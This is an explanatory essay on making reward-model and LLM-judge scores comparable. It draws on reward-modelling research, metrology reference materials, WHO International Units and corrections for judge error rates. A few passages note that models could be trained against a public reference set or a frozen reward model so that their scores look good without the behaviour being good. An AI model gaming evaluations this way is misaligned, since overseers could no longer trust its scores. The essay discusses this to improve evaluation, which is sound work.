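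Prompt-level differences matter when a developer uses a reward model to filter training data, because the filter compares responses to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the top 30% of 1,512 HelpSteer responses, four for each of 378 prompts. The six models' selections had mean human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection.

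To test whether the differences between prompts were meaningless offsets, the researchers subtracted from each prompt's rewards the mean reward of twelve reference responses written by two small language models. Removing meaningless offsets should improve the selection. The ranking within each prompt stayed the same, but the selected responses got worse for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and for both Claude judges. The filter took fewer responses from the prompts with the best answers and more from those with the worst. On two other datasets, which measured the content of summaries and how well responses followed formatting instructions, subtraction also lowered quality in 11 of 12 cases.

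The offsets therefore contain real information, even in the three models whose training didn't constrain them. This is plausibly because a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt and can't set each offset independently. But the offsets are still far from giving prompts a common zero. A reward threshold that kept 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half, and for five of the six models it kept 46% to 60% of responses in HelpSteer2. When the researchers gave five policy models different mixes of prompts and ranked the models by mean reward, the ranking differed from the one on the full set of prompts in up to 12 of 20 trials, depending on the reward model.

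Accuracy on preference pairs does not reveal this problem. In a controlled experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on HelpSteer ratings, with and without information about each prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version without it had higher pair accuracy (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it selected were rated 0.118 points lower. It is unclear whether better selection leads to a better policy model. A preliminary experiment found no difference between policy models trained on differently filtered data.

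### What a gap of 1 means

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one response to the other. A gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.72. This is a real unit, but it depends on the pool of raters. Suppose one response is better than another by 2 on some scale of quality, and raters perceive quality with random noise of size τ. The reward gap is then 2/τ. For the same two responses, the gap is 2 and 88% of raters choose the better one if τ = 1, but the gap is 1 and only 73% do if τ = 2.

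Choices alone cannot separate the scale of quality from the scale of noise. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which models reward as a weighted sum of several attributes, shows that multiplying the weights and the noise by the same constant leaves every choice probability unchanged. It removes the ambiguity by making the weights add up to 1. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), which estimates rewards together with the competence of individual crowdworkers, sets the average reward to zero and the root-mean-square reward to 1. Both constraints are conventions, and under the second, the unit is the spread of rewards in the dataset, so adding some terrible responses would shrink the gaps between all the others.

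Raters can differ greatly in how sensitive they are to the same difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true difference was known. One extra step of difference raised the log-odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for the least sensitive participant and by 2.70 for the most sensitive. With no other influences, the least sensitive participant would choose correctly 61% of the time at a one-step difference, and the most sensitive 94% of the time. Two reward models, each trained on one of these participants' choices, would give score gaps that differ sixfold for the same pair of bars.

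How the developer handles split votes also changes the unit. The gap of 0.85 between the two answers about ibuprofen is the best fit to a 70–30 split of the votes. If the developer replaces the votes with a majority label, the vote counts as unanimous, and for that pair alone a larger gap always fits better. As expected, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller gaps in models trained on vote proportions than in models trained on majority labels.

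Many developers then discard the unit when they train a policy model. To keep training stable, they subtract the mean reward of a batch of responses from each reward and divide by the batch's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 become the same values as rewards of 10, 20 and 30 would. An increase of 1 on this scale is one standard deviation of that batch's rewards, and converting it back to log-odds requires knowing that standard deviation.

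Recovering a lost unit requires information from outside the comparisons. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves a version of this for a method that trains a policy model directly on preference pairs. In one formula, the score for a pair is the reward difference minus a known margin, all divided by an unknown scale. For responses a, b and c, adding the scores for a–b and b–c and subtracting the score for a–c cancels the reward differences, leaving only the margins and the scale. If each margin is 1, the result is −1 divided by the scale, so the scale can be calculated. If the margins are 1, 1 and 2, they cancel too, and the scale stays unknown. Someone has to supply margins that don't cancel, in raw reward units, much as a metrologist supplies a known weight.

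Information about the strength of preferences helps in another way. As Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank*, someone who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes has not revealed which preference is stronger. Their method ranks comparisons by strength, using signals such as how quickly a rater answered. In simulations, it performed as well as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model while using only 61% to 83% of the data. Under suitable assumptions, such rankings determine rewards up to a linear transformation, like the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit. One could then say that one difference in reward is twice as large as another, but the zero and the unit would still be a matter of choice.

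### Preferences that fit no scale

A reward scale also requires preferences to be numerically consistent. Suppose 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. The log-odds of each preference is 1, so A's reward must be 2 above C's and 88% should prefer A to C. If only 73% do, no three rewards can reproduce the figures, even though the majorities give the consistent order A, B, C. Xing proves that, for responses linked by comparisons, rewards matching all the probabilities exist if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop. Here the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

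In Xing's model, such loops arise because some differences are harder to notice than others. The log-odds for a pair is the difference in reward that a rater would perceive after full deliberation, multiplied by an attention factor, plus a default such as a liking for familiar formats. If the attention factor is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, it only rescales the rewards. If it varies from pair to pair, the log-odds around a loop generally don't add up to zero, and a Bradley–Terry fit can get the order wrong.

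For example, let A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C because B's advantage over C is obvious. Each majority is correct, but with equal numbers of votes on the three pairs, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which wrongly ranks B above A. More votes in the same proportions would make these estimates more precise without correcting the ranking. A zero loop sum does not guarantee that the rewards are right either, since a uniform liking for concise answers would keep the sum at zero and become part of the reward.

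Xing looked for loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, using 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of language models. The part of the log-odds that no single scale could represent made up 4.2% of their total squared size, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with only sampling noise. Noise would produce an excess this large less than 1% of the time. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result to p = 0.06. Pooling votes across many prompts and voters could also produce loops, even if every voter paid attention.

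The misfit was only about 0.003 bits of information per vote, so one scale describes average preferences between these models quite well. This is somewhat reassuring for leaderboards but less so for safety, where the important difference may be a subtle error that most raters miss. A 50–50 vote could mean either that two responses are equally good or that nobody saw the problem.

### Anchors as fixed points

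Historically, the Celsius scale had two fixed points. The freezing point of water set the zero, and the boiling point set the size of the degree, which was one hundredth of the interval between them. Anchors, which are responses or levels of quality with agreed values, could do the same for rewards. The number of anchors a scale needs depends on what the training data do not determine. One anchor per prompt is enough for a Bradley–Terry model, because the model fixes the size of the noise by assumption.

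Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let raters reject all the responses on offer and define the reward of rejection as zero. A response's reward is then the log-odds of choosing it over rejection. If 60% of raters choose a response and 20% reject everything, its reward is log(60/20), or about 1.1. A positive reward means raters are more likely to choose the response than to reject the whole set.

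A developer can easily move this zero by accident. Suppose raters accept a single response 80% of the time, and the developer rebalances the data so that acceptances and rejections are equally common. Every reward then falls by log 4, or about 1.39, under Rho and Lee's formula, and many acceptable responses get negative rewards. The quality needed to score zero also varies by design. Rho and Lee expect raters to set a higher bar for a factual question than for a creative task, so responses that score zero on both are equally acceptable but not equal in quality.

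Ratings are another possible source of anchors. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) treats a rating as a comparison between the item and a threshold in the rater's mind, with noise from judging the item and from uncertainty about where the threshold lies. That threshold can differ greatly between people. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements, annotators' average scores on a scale from 1 to 5 ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of extreme scores they gave ranged from 10% to 81%. They agreed more when they compared items in pairs, but such comparisons contain no level that could serve as an anchor.

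### Two anchors for a mean and a spread

Fang and colleagues study a model with more freedom than Bradley–Terry. It gives each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, which represents how much people's opinions of the response vary. The probability that a rater prefers a to b is

P = Φ((r(a) − r(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Their first proposition states that adding a constant to every r changes none of these probabilities, and neither does multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number. Preference pairs thus leave both the zero and the unit open.

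Their second proposition shows that two anchors settle both. Choose two levels of quality, with values t₁ < t₂, and find the proportions q₁ and q₂ of raters who place a response above each level. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to these proportions, so that Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂. Then

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s·z₁.

Suppose "barely acceptable" has the value 0 and "good" has the value 1. If 69% of raters put a response above the lower level and 31% put it above the upper one, z₁ is about 0.5 and z₂ about −0.5, which gives a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 1. If the proportions for a second response are 98% and 2%, the mean is again 0.5 but the spread is 0.24. Raters disagree about the first response, whereas nearly all of them consider the second one middling. A direct comparison between the two would split 50–50 and would not reveal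 this difference. The spread is different from the standard uncertainty of the mean, which would shrink as more raters took part.

The proof assumes that opinions of each response follow a normal distribution, that the anchor labels and the preferences reflect the same underlying opinions, and that the two levels stay fixed for every prompt and rater. The last assumption is doubtful for human ratings, because the aesthetic annotators' averages differed. To show that a trained model approaches the true values as the amount of data grows, Fang and colleagues also assume that the mean and spread vary smoothly and within bounds. The smaller of the two datasets, preferences or anchor labels, then limits the precision.

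In a simulation with known values, the two-anchor model recovered both the mean and the spread, while models trained only on preferences did not. The researchers then trained reward models on four real datasets with split votes. Trained on MultiPref, a version of the two-anchor model using labels from the DeepSeek-V4-Flash judge reached 80.4% accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark, against 71.7% for Bradley–Terry, but did slightly worse on the PPE-P benchmark (58.2% against 59.3%). Trained on HelpSteer3, it did better on both RewardBench (83.8% against 79.4%) and PPE-P (61.4% against 60.9%). Using only half of the anchor labels reduced accuracy only slightly.

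These gains are little evidence that the zero is right, because accuracy on pairs does not depend on where the zero lies. They may also come partly from the extra information in the anchor labels, which another reward model or a judge produced. Fang and colleagues placed the two anchors at fixed percentiles of that model's scores on the training set. A response above the upper anchor was therefore one that another uncalibrated reward model had ranked highly within one dataset, and a different dataset would have moved the anchor. The proposition shows that two good anchors would be enough, but the anchors in the experiments did not have independently agreed values.

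The same need arises when an evaluator wants to say that a policy model is better at medical advice than at poetry. Comparing responses to the same prompt cannot support that claim, however many pairs are compared. Raters could link the zeros of the two domains by comparing responses across prompts and judging which one does its own job better. Or they could place responses in both domains relative to the same two levels, which would also correct for differences in noise if pharmacists agree with one another more than poetry readers do. Either way, someone has to decide what makes a poem as good as a piece of medical advice. Calibrating a Celsius thermometer requires no such decision, because pure water freezes at the same temperature in every laboratory at a given pressure.

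## What could serve as a reference, and who would keep it

Anchors make scores from different organisations comparable only if the organisations share them and somebody maintains them. Laboratories often share a reference material for this purpose, such as a hardness block or a bottle of serum. The Joint Committee for Traceability in Laboratory Medicine (JCTLM), following the metrology vocabulary, calls such a material *certified* when an authoritative body issues it with documents that give at least one property value with its uncertainty and traceability.

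### What a reference material needs

A reference material needs an assigned value with an uncertainty, and it must also be homogeneous and stable. If some bottles in a batch of serum are stronger than others, two laboratories that buy from the batch have different references. If the serum weakens in storage, the certified value is wrong for bottles opened later.

A reference also needs commutability, which is easier to overlook. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) explain in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification* that the same amount of the measurand must produce the same response whether it is in the reference material or in a routine sample. Suppose two blood tests both correctly read 100 for a patient's sample. A reference material with a certified value of 100 reads 100 on the first test but 80 on the second, because a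 preservative interferes. A technician who calibrates the second test with this material will multiply its readings by 1.25, changing the patient's correct result to 125, even though the certified value is right and the technician made no mistake.

A material can be commutable for one pair of measurement procedures but not for another. *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices* reports, for example, that the World Health Organization (WHO) standard behaves differently from patients' virus when mixed into whole blood. The standard contains virus grown in tissue culture because laboratories struggle to obtain enough from patients. The paper adds that laboratories do not routinely check commutability, partly because studies across several sites are hard to organise.

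### International Units

Biologists have long had to measure things that have no physical unit. The strength of a vaccine or an antitoxin is an effect on living systems. *Standardisation*, a page from NIBSC, the British institute that develops more than 90% of WHO's biological standards, explains that SI units cannot express this strength. Laboratories have to use biological tests, which are inherently variable.

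Emil von Behring found in Berlin that serum from horses inoculated with diphtheria could treat patients, but some batches were much stronger than others. *International Biological Reference Preparations for Epidemic Infectious Diseases* reports that production succeeded in France but yielded an ineffective product in England. Paul Ehrlich's solution, from the 1890s, was to keep one serum as the standard and state the potency of every other batch relative to it. *Applying the science of measurement to biology* recounts that this led to the first International Unit. The League of Nations began supplying reference preparations in the 1920s, and WHO later took over.

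Today several laboratories test each candidate preparation with a range of methods, according to WHO's *Providing International biological reference standards*. An expert committee reviews the results, and designated custodian laboratories store and distribute the preparation. *Availability and use of Standards in vaccine development* calls the number of units in a preparation arbitrary, but this is harmless as long as everyone uses the same standard.

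Each laboratory then calibrates its own working standard to conserve the scarce international one. *Development and validation of a pseudotyped virus neutralization assay* compared Lassa virus antibodies in pooled plasma from recovered patients with the WHO standard in six separate runs, and gave the pool a value of 31.8 International Units per millilitre (95% confidence interval 27.6 to 36.6). Any result that relies on the pool carries that uncertainty of about 15% in either direction. Hospital tests use similar but longer chains. *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch of a secondary calibrator* describes how certified materials are used to assign values to a manufacturer's calibrators, so that patients get equivalent results whichever test their hospital uses and doctors can apply common thresholds.

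Makers of botulinum toxin, which doctors use to treat muscle spasms and wrinkles, share no such chain. Each company defines its own unit with a proprietary standard, and *Update on Non-Interchangeability of Botulinum Neurotoxin Products* warns that units of different products are not interchangeable. Companies with private reward models are in much the same position. A shared standard doesn't always make products comparable. The same review notes that one exists for infliximab, an antibody drug, but only for each manufacturer's quality control, not for comparing products.

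### Raters as the reference

Three candidates for an alignment reference are a specified panel of human raters, a fixed set of responses with agreed values, and a frozen reward model with public weights. The table compares them against the requirements.

| Requirement | Panel of raters | Responses with agreed values | Frozen reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value with uncertainty | From the spread of votes | From the panel that valued them | Unknown until a panel supplies values |
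| Homogeneity | Depends on recruitment | Copies are identical | Copies are identical |
| Stability | Opinions and raters change | The text stays the same, but its value may change | The weights stay the same, but the meaning of a high score may change |
| Commutability | Not an issue if the panel rates the real responses | Needs testing for each reward model | Errors may differ between policy models |

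A panel is a reference procedure, so its keeper would have to specify the raters, their instructions and how to combine their votes. Individual raters are a poor reference because they often disagree. Two raters choosing at random would agree on half of all pairs. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the people who compared responses for its InstructGPT models agreed about 73% of the time, and Anthropic reported about 63% agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers.

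A panel can give a precise value even when its members disagree. If 70 of 100 raters prefer the same response in a pair, the standard uncertainty from the choice of raters is about 4.6 percentage points, and 1,000 raters would reduce it to 1.4. Yet two raters picked at random would agree on that pair only 58% of the time. A low agreement rate alone therefore isn't enough to distinguish careless raters from careful ones with different preferences.

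Careless labelling certainly happens. In 2022 Anthropic released HH-RLHF, a set of preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness that many researchers have used. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, had GPT-4 choose the better response in each pair four times. They discarded pairs on which its choices split two to two, pairs with an empty response or two identical ones, and pairs whose preferred response was toxic. They kept the rest, including pairs on which GPT-4 mostly contradicted the original label. On the mixed test set that remained, ten models matched the new labels between 46% and 80% of the time; random guessing would give 50%.

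These accuracies measure agreement with GPT-4, because no human relabelled the pairs. The two best models, both from the Starling family, had trained on responses GPT-4 had ranked, which may have helped them. An empty response is an error, but a crowdworker who disagreed with GPT-4 may have had a different preference. Discarding the even splits removed many close cases, where a reference panel would be most useful. Newer methods, such as the one in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, instead estimate how competent each crowdworker is.

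### How long a panel's values last

*Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) examines a crowd-rated benchmark, WS353, as if it were a laboratory instrument. WS353 contains 353 pairs of words, and 13 to 16 people rated the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10. An AI system's score is the correlation between its ranking of the pairs and the ranking by average human rating.

Ratings of the same pair by different people typically had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so an average of 13 ratings has a standard uncertainty of about 0.5 points (1.7/√13). Raters disagreed much more on some pairs. For "precedent" and "antecedent", one gave 9.5 and another gave 0.

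The researchers then recruited 50 new raters and gave them the original guidelines. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.59 for both groups, and the old and new averages had a rank correlation of 0.87. But the average rating for "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19, far more than sampling error would produce. Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1994 and died about 15 years before the study came out. Welty and colleagues note that many of the largest changes involved named people or things whose reputation had changed.

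In a test of the smallest difference that WS353 can detect, raters saw two word pairs together and said which was more similar. Their choices agreed with the original averages 95% of the time once the averages were at least 1.8 points apart. About 46% of all possible comparisons in the benchmark involve a smaller gap.

Welty and colleagues also reanalysed four published systems with scores from 0.739 to 0.841. When they calculated each system's correlation with each rater separately, the results varied so much between raters that no two systems differed significantly. They concluded that WS353 could not distinguish the systems, which is probably too strong. Their statistics are consistent with a test that treats the raters for each system as a separate group, but every system was compared with the same raters, so a paired test would have been more sensitive. The four systems also ranked in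 the same order with the new raters and with a third group.

The best system scored 0.670 against the third group's averages, lower than the worst system scored against the original averages. A developer who compared a new result with an old one would have seen a decline caused entirely by the change of raters. A report of an alignment score that relies on a panel therefore needs to identify the panel and its date, and the keeper of the reference needs to repeat the exercise often enough to notice when values have changed.

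### Responses with agreed values

One panel could instead assign values to a fixed set of responses, which evaluators would then reuse. Copies of a text file are identical, so the set would be more homogeneous than any reference serum. The text is also stable, but its correct value may change. A good answer about a drug's risks becomes a bad one when doctors discover a new risk, so the certificate would need an expiry date.

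Commutability is the harder requirement. Suppose a panel gives 6 out of 10 to both a reference response from 2024 and a response from a new policy model. A reward model gives the old response 1.0 and the new one 1.8, because the policy model has learned a style that the reward model overrates. An evaluator who calibrates with the old response will conclude that the new one deserves more than a 6. The cultured virus causes the same problem when it is used as a reference for virus from patients.

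The keeper could test for this by having the panel and the reward model both score the reference set and a sample of current responses. If the relation between panel values and rewards is the same for both sets, within the uncertainties, the reference responses are commutable for that reward model. Each reward model would need its own test, which might have to be repeated when a policy model with a new style appears.

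### A frozen reward model as a working standard

A frozen reward model can score any response without the cost of recruiting raters. But nobody can state the uncertainty of the model's scores as measurements of human preference until a panel of raters has supplied reference values. If the model's weights are public, developers can also train policy models directly against them, which makes a high score weaker evidence of good behaviour.

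This makes the frozen model a doubtful choice for the top of the traceability chain. It could be more useful lower down, like the Lassa laboratory's pooled plasma. A panel would assign values to a set of responses, the keeper would use that set to calibrate the model, and evaluators would use the model for everyday comparisons. The panel would still have to check the model against new kinds of response.

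### Public and sequestered references

If the keeper publishes the reference responses and their values, anyone can check them for mistakes, but anyone can also train a reward model on them. A model trained on the set may return the agreed value for every response in it, so its calibration would look excellent even if it misjudged other responses. A shop scale that displayed the right mass only for the inspector's weight would pass inspection in the same way. Developers could train on the set by accident, because they collect huge amounts of training text from the web.

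Alternatively, the keeper can sequester the data by holding it and running the tests itself. In July 2026 NIST (2026) published a road map for such a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Data providers give NIST an unpublished dataset and a task, and model providers submit models for testing. NIST plans to publish each model's name and scores with the dataset, task, metric and measures of uncertainty. AITE launched with three tests and results from one model, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks, datasets or subject areas.

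According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first tests cover quantum dots, genomics and events in videos. NIST treats submitted data and models as controlled information and warns against expecting results to carry over to new data and tasks. The programme is a working example that an alignment reference could follow, but it does not yet include such a reference.

Sequestering a reference set weakens traceability. Liu and colleagues could find empty and duplicated responses in HH-RLHF because Anthropic had published it. With a sequestered set, outsiders have to trust the keeper to find such errors, and they cannot judge whether the responses resemble the ones they want to score. This secrecy fits poorly with a 2023 draft of the metrology vocabulary, in which JCGM emphasises the transparency of metrology's processes more than its focus on quantities.

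WHO also restricts access to its standards, typically sending them to national control laboratories, manufacturers and other qualified laboratories, but those laboratories can test the material themselves. The keeper of an alignment reference could allow similar checks by publishing the panel's instructions, the uncertainties and a sample of responses, admitting outside auditors, and releasing the full set once it is no longer in use.

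Sets would then need regular replacement, which is normal for biological standards. A WHO committee established 12 new or replacement standards at one meeting in April 2026, according to NIBSC's *New standards established at WHO Expert Committee on Biological Standardisation April meeting* (2026). To preserve the scale, one panel would have to assign values to the old and new sets together before the old set was withdrawn. If each handover added an independent standard uncertainty of 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, four handovers would add 0.2 points.

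### What the measurement institutes have done

Several national measurement institutes have taken an interest in AI, but none of the programmes described here keeps a reference for alignment.

The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) held a workshop on AI on 11 March 2026, as part of a forum on metrology and digitalisation. The agenda, *AI in a metrological context* (2026), included a session on AI safety, metrics and the role of measurement institutes, and a closing discussion of the future role of AI at the institutes, subtitled "assist or assess?". In BIPM's *Keynote presentations from FORUM-MD 2026* (2026), Louise Wright of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the British measurement institute, argued that test and training data should be traceable, that tests should address clearly defined risks and that AI outputs should come with uncertainties. The document announces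 no reference dataset. The forum will review progress in February 2027.

In *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI*, NPL's Paul Duncan argues for involving the institutes because they can work with competing companies without a commercial interest in the result. He suggests that they develop quality-assured benchmark datasets from calibrated measurements. That is a natural extension of their work for images or sensor readings, but for alignment somebody would first have to create the calibrated measurements.

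The French institute LNE has discussed generative AI more directly. BIPM's *NMI Directors’ Workshop Highlights AI as a Key Topic for Metrology* describes a talk by LNE's Agnès Delaborde on bias, uncertainty and the certification of models. At the same workshop, Tobias Schäffter of the German institute PTB spoke about reference data for AI.

China has the broadest plan. Its market regulator and its National Development and Reform Commission issued a guideline on AI metrology, which Xinhua's *Chinese authorities unveil roadmap for AI metrology capacity building* (2026) reported on 28 May. Huanqiu's *两部门发文围绕六大部分系统布局,聚焦人工智能测量问题* (2026) reports that the guideline addresses unclear parameters, inconsistent methods and results that are hard to trace. People who compare alignment scores face the same problems. According to Tang's *Advancing AI Metrology Capabilities* (2026), the guideline provides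 for standard reference datasets and test datasets, and aims to make AI performance "measurable, comparable and traceable". The regulator plans to build research centres and start pilot projects in areas such as healthcare.

A reference is easier to create for medical diagnosis than for alignment, because later tests can often establish whether a patient had the disease. The first AITE tasks likewise concern scientific data and events in videos. An institute that moved on to alignment would have to decide whose judgements to use as reference values.

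### Who chooses the values

If developers train their models to satisfy an official reference, the body that chooses the raters or the written policy has considerable influence over how those models behave. Critics can fairly object that this body is also choosing the models' values.

The example of International Units does not resolve this objection. If Ehrlich had kept a stronger serum as the standard, every batch would have had a lower number, but the batches would have ranked in the same order. A different panel of raters, however, could reverse the order of the responses.

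Companies that train private reward models already select raters and write guidelines, usually out of public view. A published reference would at least expose these choices to criticism. But an official reference could do more damage than a private one. If regulators and large customers adopted it, its keeper's mistakes would affect every developer at once, whereas companies with separate reward models may make different mistakes.

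Several references would reduce this risk. *The First WHO International Standard for Adalimumab* (Wadhwa, Bird and colleagues, 2021) reports that the standard for this antibody drug has a separate unit for each biological activity tested. One set of responses could similarly have separate values from a Kenyan panel, a Norwegian panel and a panel of pharmacists who judge only accuracy. Developers might then report only the result from the panel that favoured their model, so they would have to report all of the results or name the panel in advance.

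Another option is for a legislature or a public consultation to choose the groups and policies, and for a measurement institute to recruit the raters, calculate the uncertainties and store the reference set. Duncan is right that such institutes are independent of the companies they would assess, but they are government-backed, and a government might want chatbots to avoid criticising it. It could build that preference into the reference set even if the institute calculated the uncertainties perfectly. A comparison with other countries' panels would probably expose the interference on questions of medical fact, but it might not on contested political questions, because honest panels would disagree about those too.

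## Calibrating a reward model or judge against human judgement

To calibrate a reward model or judge, an evaluator compares its readings with a panel's reference values for the same responses. For a judge that only passes or fails responses, the resulting correction takes one line of algebra. But it requires many human labels, and it can fail when the evaluator applies it to a different policy model.

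### Three meanings of "calibration"

AI researchers use the word for three different procedures. Only one relates an instrument's readings to the values of a reference, as metrologists require.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) does this for numerical grades. A cheap judge grades every response, and a more expensive evaluator labels a small share of them. The method then fits a curve that gives the average label for each grade and never falls as the grade rises. If responses with a grade of 7 have an average label of 0.6, a later 7 counts as 0.6. The curve can depend on the length of the response, which helps if the judge overrates long answers. In the main experiment the expensive evaluator was GPT-5, so the curve relates one model's grades to another's labels, but the same method would work with a panel's values.

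Probability calibration is the match between predicted and observed frequencies, such as the share of raters who choose the false answer about ibuprofen. Researchers usually measure it with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins, measure the gap between predicted and observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of pairs. Human choices serve as a reference here only for differences in score between two responses to the same prompt. A reward model with no calibration error can therefore still have a different arbitrary zero for every prompt.

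The remaining procedure, from *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025), turns rewards into ranks. It samples responses to a prompt from a fixed base model and computes the share that a new response outscores, counting ties as half. A response that outscores 90 out of 100 gets 0.90. Adding a constant to every reward for the prompt leaves this figure unchanged, so the procedure removes the arbitrary zero. However, it involves no human judgement. The base model's own responses average 0.5 under any reward model, even one that scores responses at random, and a mediocre response can get 0.90 if the base model is weak.

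### Uncertainty estimates from reward models

Some reward models give an uncertainty along with each reward. In an ensemble, for example, a developer trains several versions from different random starting points, averages their rewards and uses their standard deviation as the uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods: two kinds of ensemble, a method that randomly switches off parts of a single network, and a Bayesian method that estimates how tightly the data constrain the network's final layer.

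Suppose the rewards of the two answers about ibuprofen are 2.10 ± 0.30 and 1.25 ± 0.30. The gap between them could be from 0.25 to 1.45, so the predicted share of raters who choose the false answer is between 56% and 81%. Since the two reward intervals don't overlap, *RewardUQ* would class this prediction as confident.

The arbitrary zero can also inflate uncertainty estimates from an ensemble. Two members can give the same result for every comparison while one scores every response 5 points higher, and the standard deviation between their scores would then look like a large uncertainty. *RewardUQ* prevents this with an extra training penalty that keeps rewards centred near zero, a step it describes as often overlooked.

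The researchers trained models on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs each and tested them on RewardBench. They scored each method on how often it made confident predictions that were right and how often it made confident predictions that were wrong. The Bayesian method did best in most settings, but an ensemble beat it when the models were trained on UltraFeedback. The size of the underlying model and its earlier training mattered most. Methods that keep the underlying network fixed did much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model. For the two Qwen3 models examined in detail, the expected calibration error was below 0.1, so the predicted probabilities were on average less than 10 percentage points from the observed frequencies.

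These uncertainties account for limited training data but not for errors that all members of an ensemble share. If the annotators overrated confident answers, every member will learn to do the same and the standard deviation between them will stay small, just as repeated readings on a balance with an offset agree closely. Finding such an error requires human judgements from outside the training data that do not contain the same mistake.

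### The correction for a yes/no judge

Suppose a judge passes or fails each response, and an evaluator wants to know θ, the share of responses that are really acceptable. The judge's sensitivity, q1, is the probability that it passes an acceptable response. Its specificity, q0, is the probability that it fails an unacceptable one. The judge's pass rate p therefore has two parts, the acceptable responses that it rightly passes and the unacceptable ones that it wrongly passes:

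p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes acceptable and unacceptable responses equally often. No correction is possible when J is 0.

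For example, a judge passes 800 of 1,000 responses, so p = 0.80. To find the judge's error rates, the evaluator runs it on 100 responses that people have labelled acceptable and 100 that they have labelled unacceptable. It passes 90 of the former and fails 70 of the latter, so q1 = 0.90 and q0 = 0.70. The corrected share is

θ = (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.60 ≈ 0.83.

The correction is small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. The judge wrongly fails about 83 acceptable responses and wrongly passes about 50 unacceptable ones. With these error rates, the errors would cancel exactly if 75% of the responses were acceptable. If only 30% were acceptable, the judge would pass 48% of the responses.

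The uncertainty changes much more. If the evaluator ignored the judge's errors, the standard uncertainty would be √(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000), or about 0.013. The corrected result also depends on estimates of q0 and q1, and dividing by J magnifies every error. With m1 acceptable and m0 unacceptable responses in the calibration set and n responses under test, the variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0] / J².

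| Source | Standard uncertainty it adds to θ | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, from 100 labelled responses | 0.042 | 74% |
| Specificity, from 100 labelled responses | 0.013 | 7% |
| Pass rate, from 1,000 judged responses | 0.021 | 19% |
| All three combined | 0.048 | 100% |

The result is 0.83 with a standard uncertainty of about 0.05, nearly four times the naive figure. The calibration set accounts for 81% of the variance, so even running the judge on a million more responses would only reduce the uncertainty to 0.044. Labelling 140 acceptable and 60 unacceptable responses, instead of 100 of each, would reduce it about as much without adding labels. Lee and colleagues give a rule for choosing this split after a small pilot.

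They also simulated a judge with the same error rates, using 1,000 test responses and 200 calibration labels. The usual 95% interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true pass rate, except at the few values where the judge's errors cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. On real Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates were also reliable, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

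### Whether the judge saves any human labels

If the evaluator had instead used the example's 200 human labels on randomly chosen responses from the model under test and ignored the judge, the standard uncertainty would have been about 0.026, roughly half that of the corrected judge. The corrected judge compares even less favourably in practice, because only one response in six is unacceptable, so people would have to label about 600 random responses to find 100 unacceptable ones. Those 600 labels alone would give an uncertainty of 0.015.

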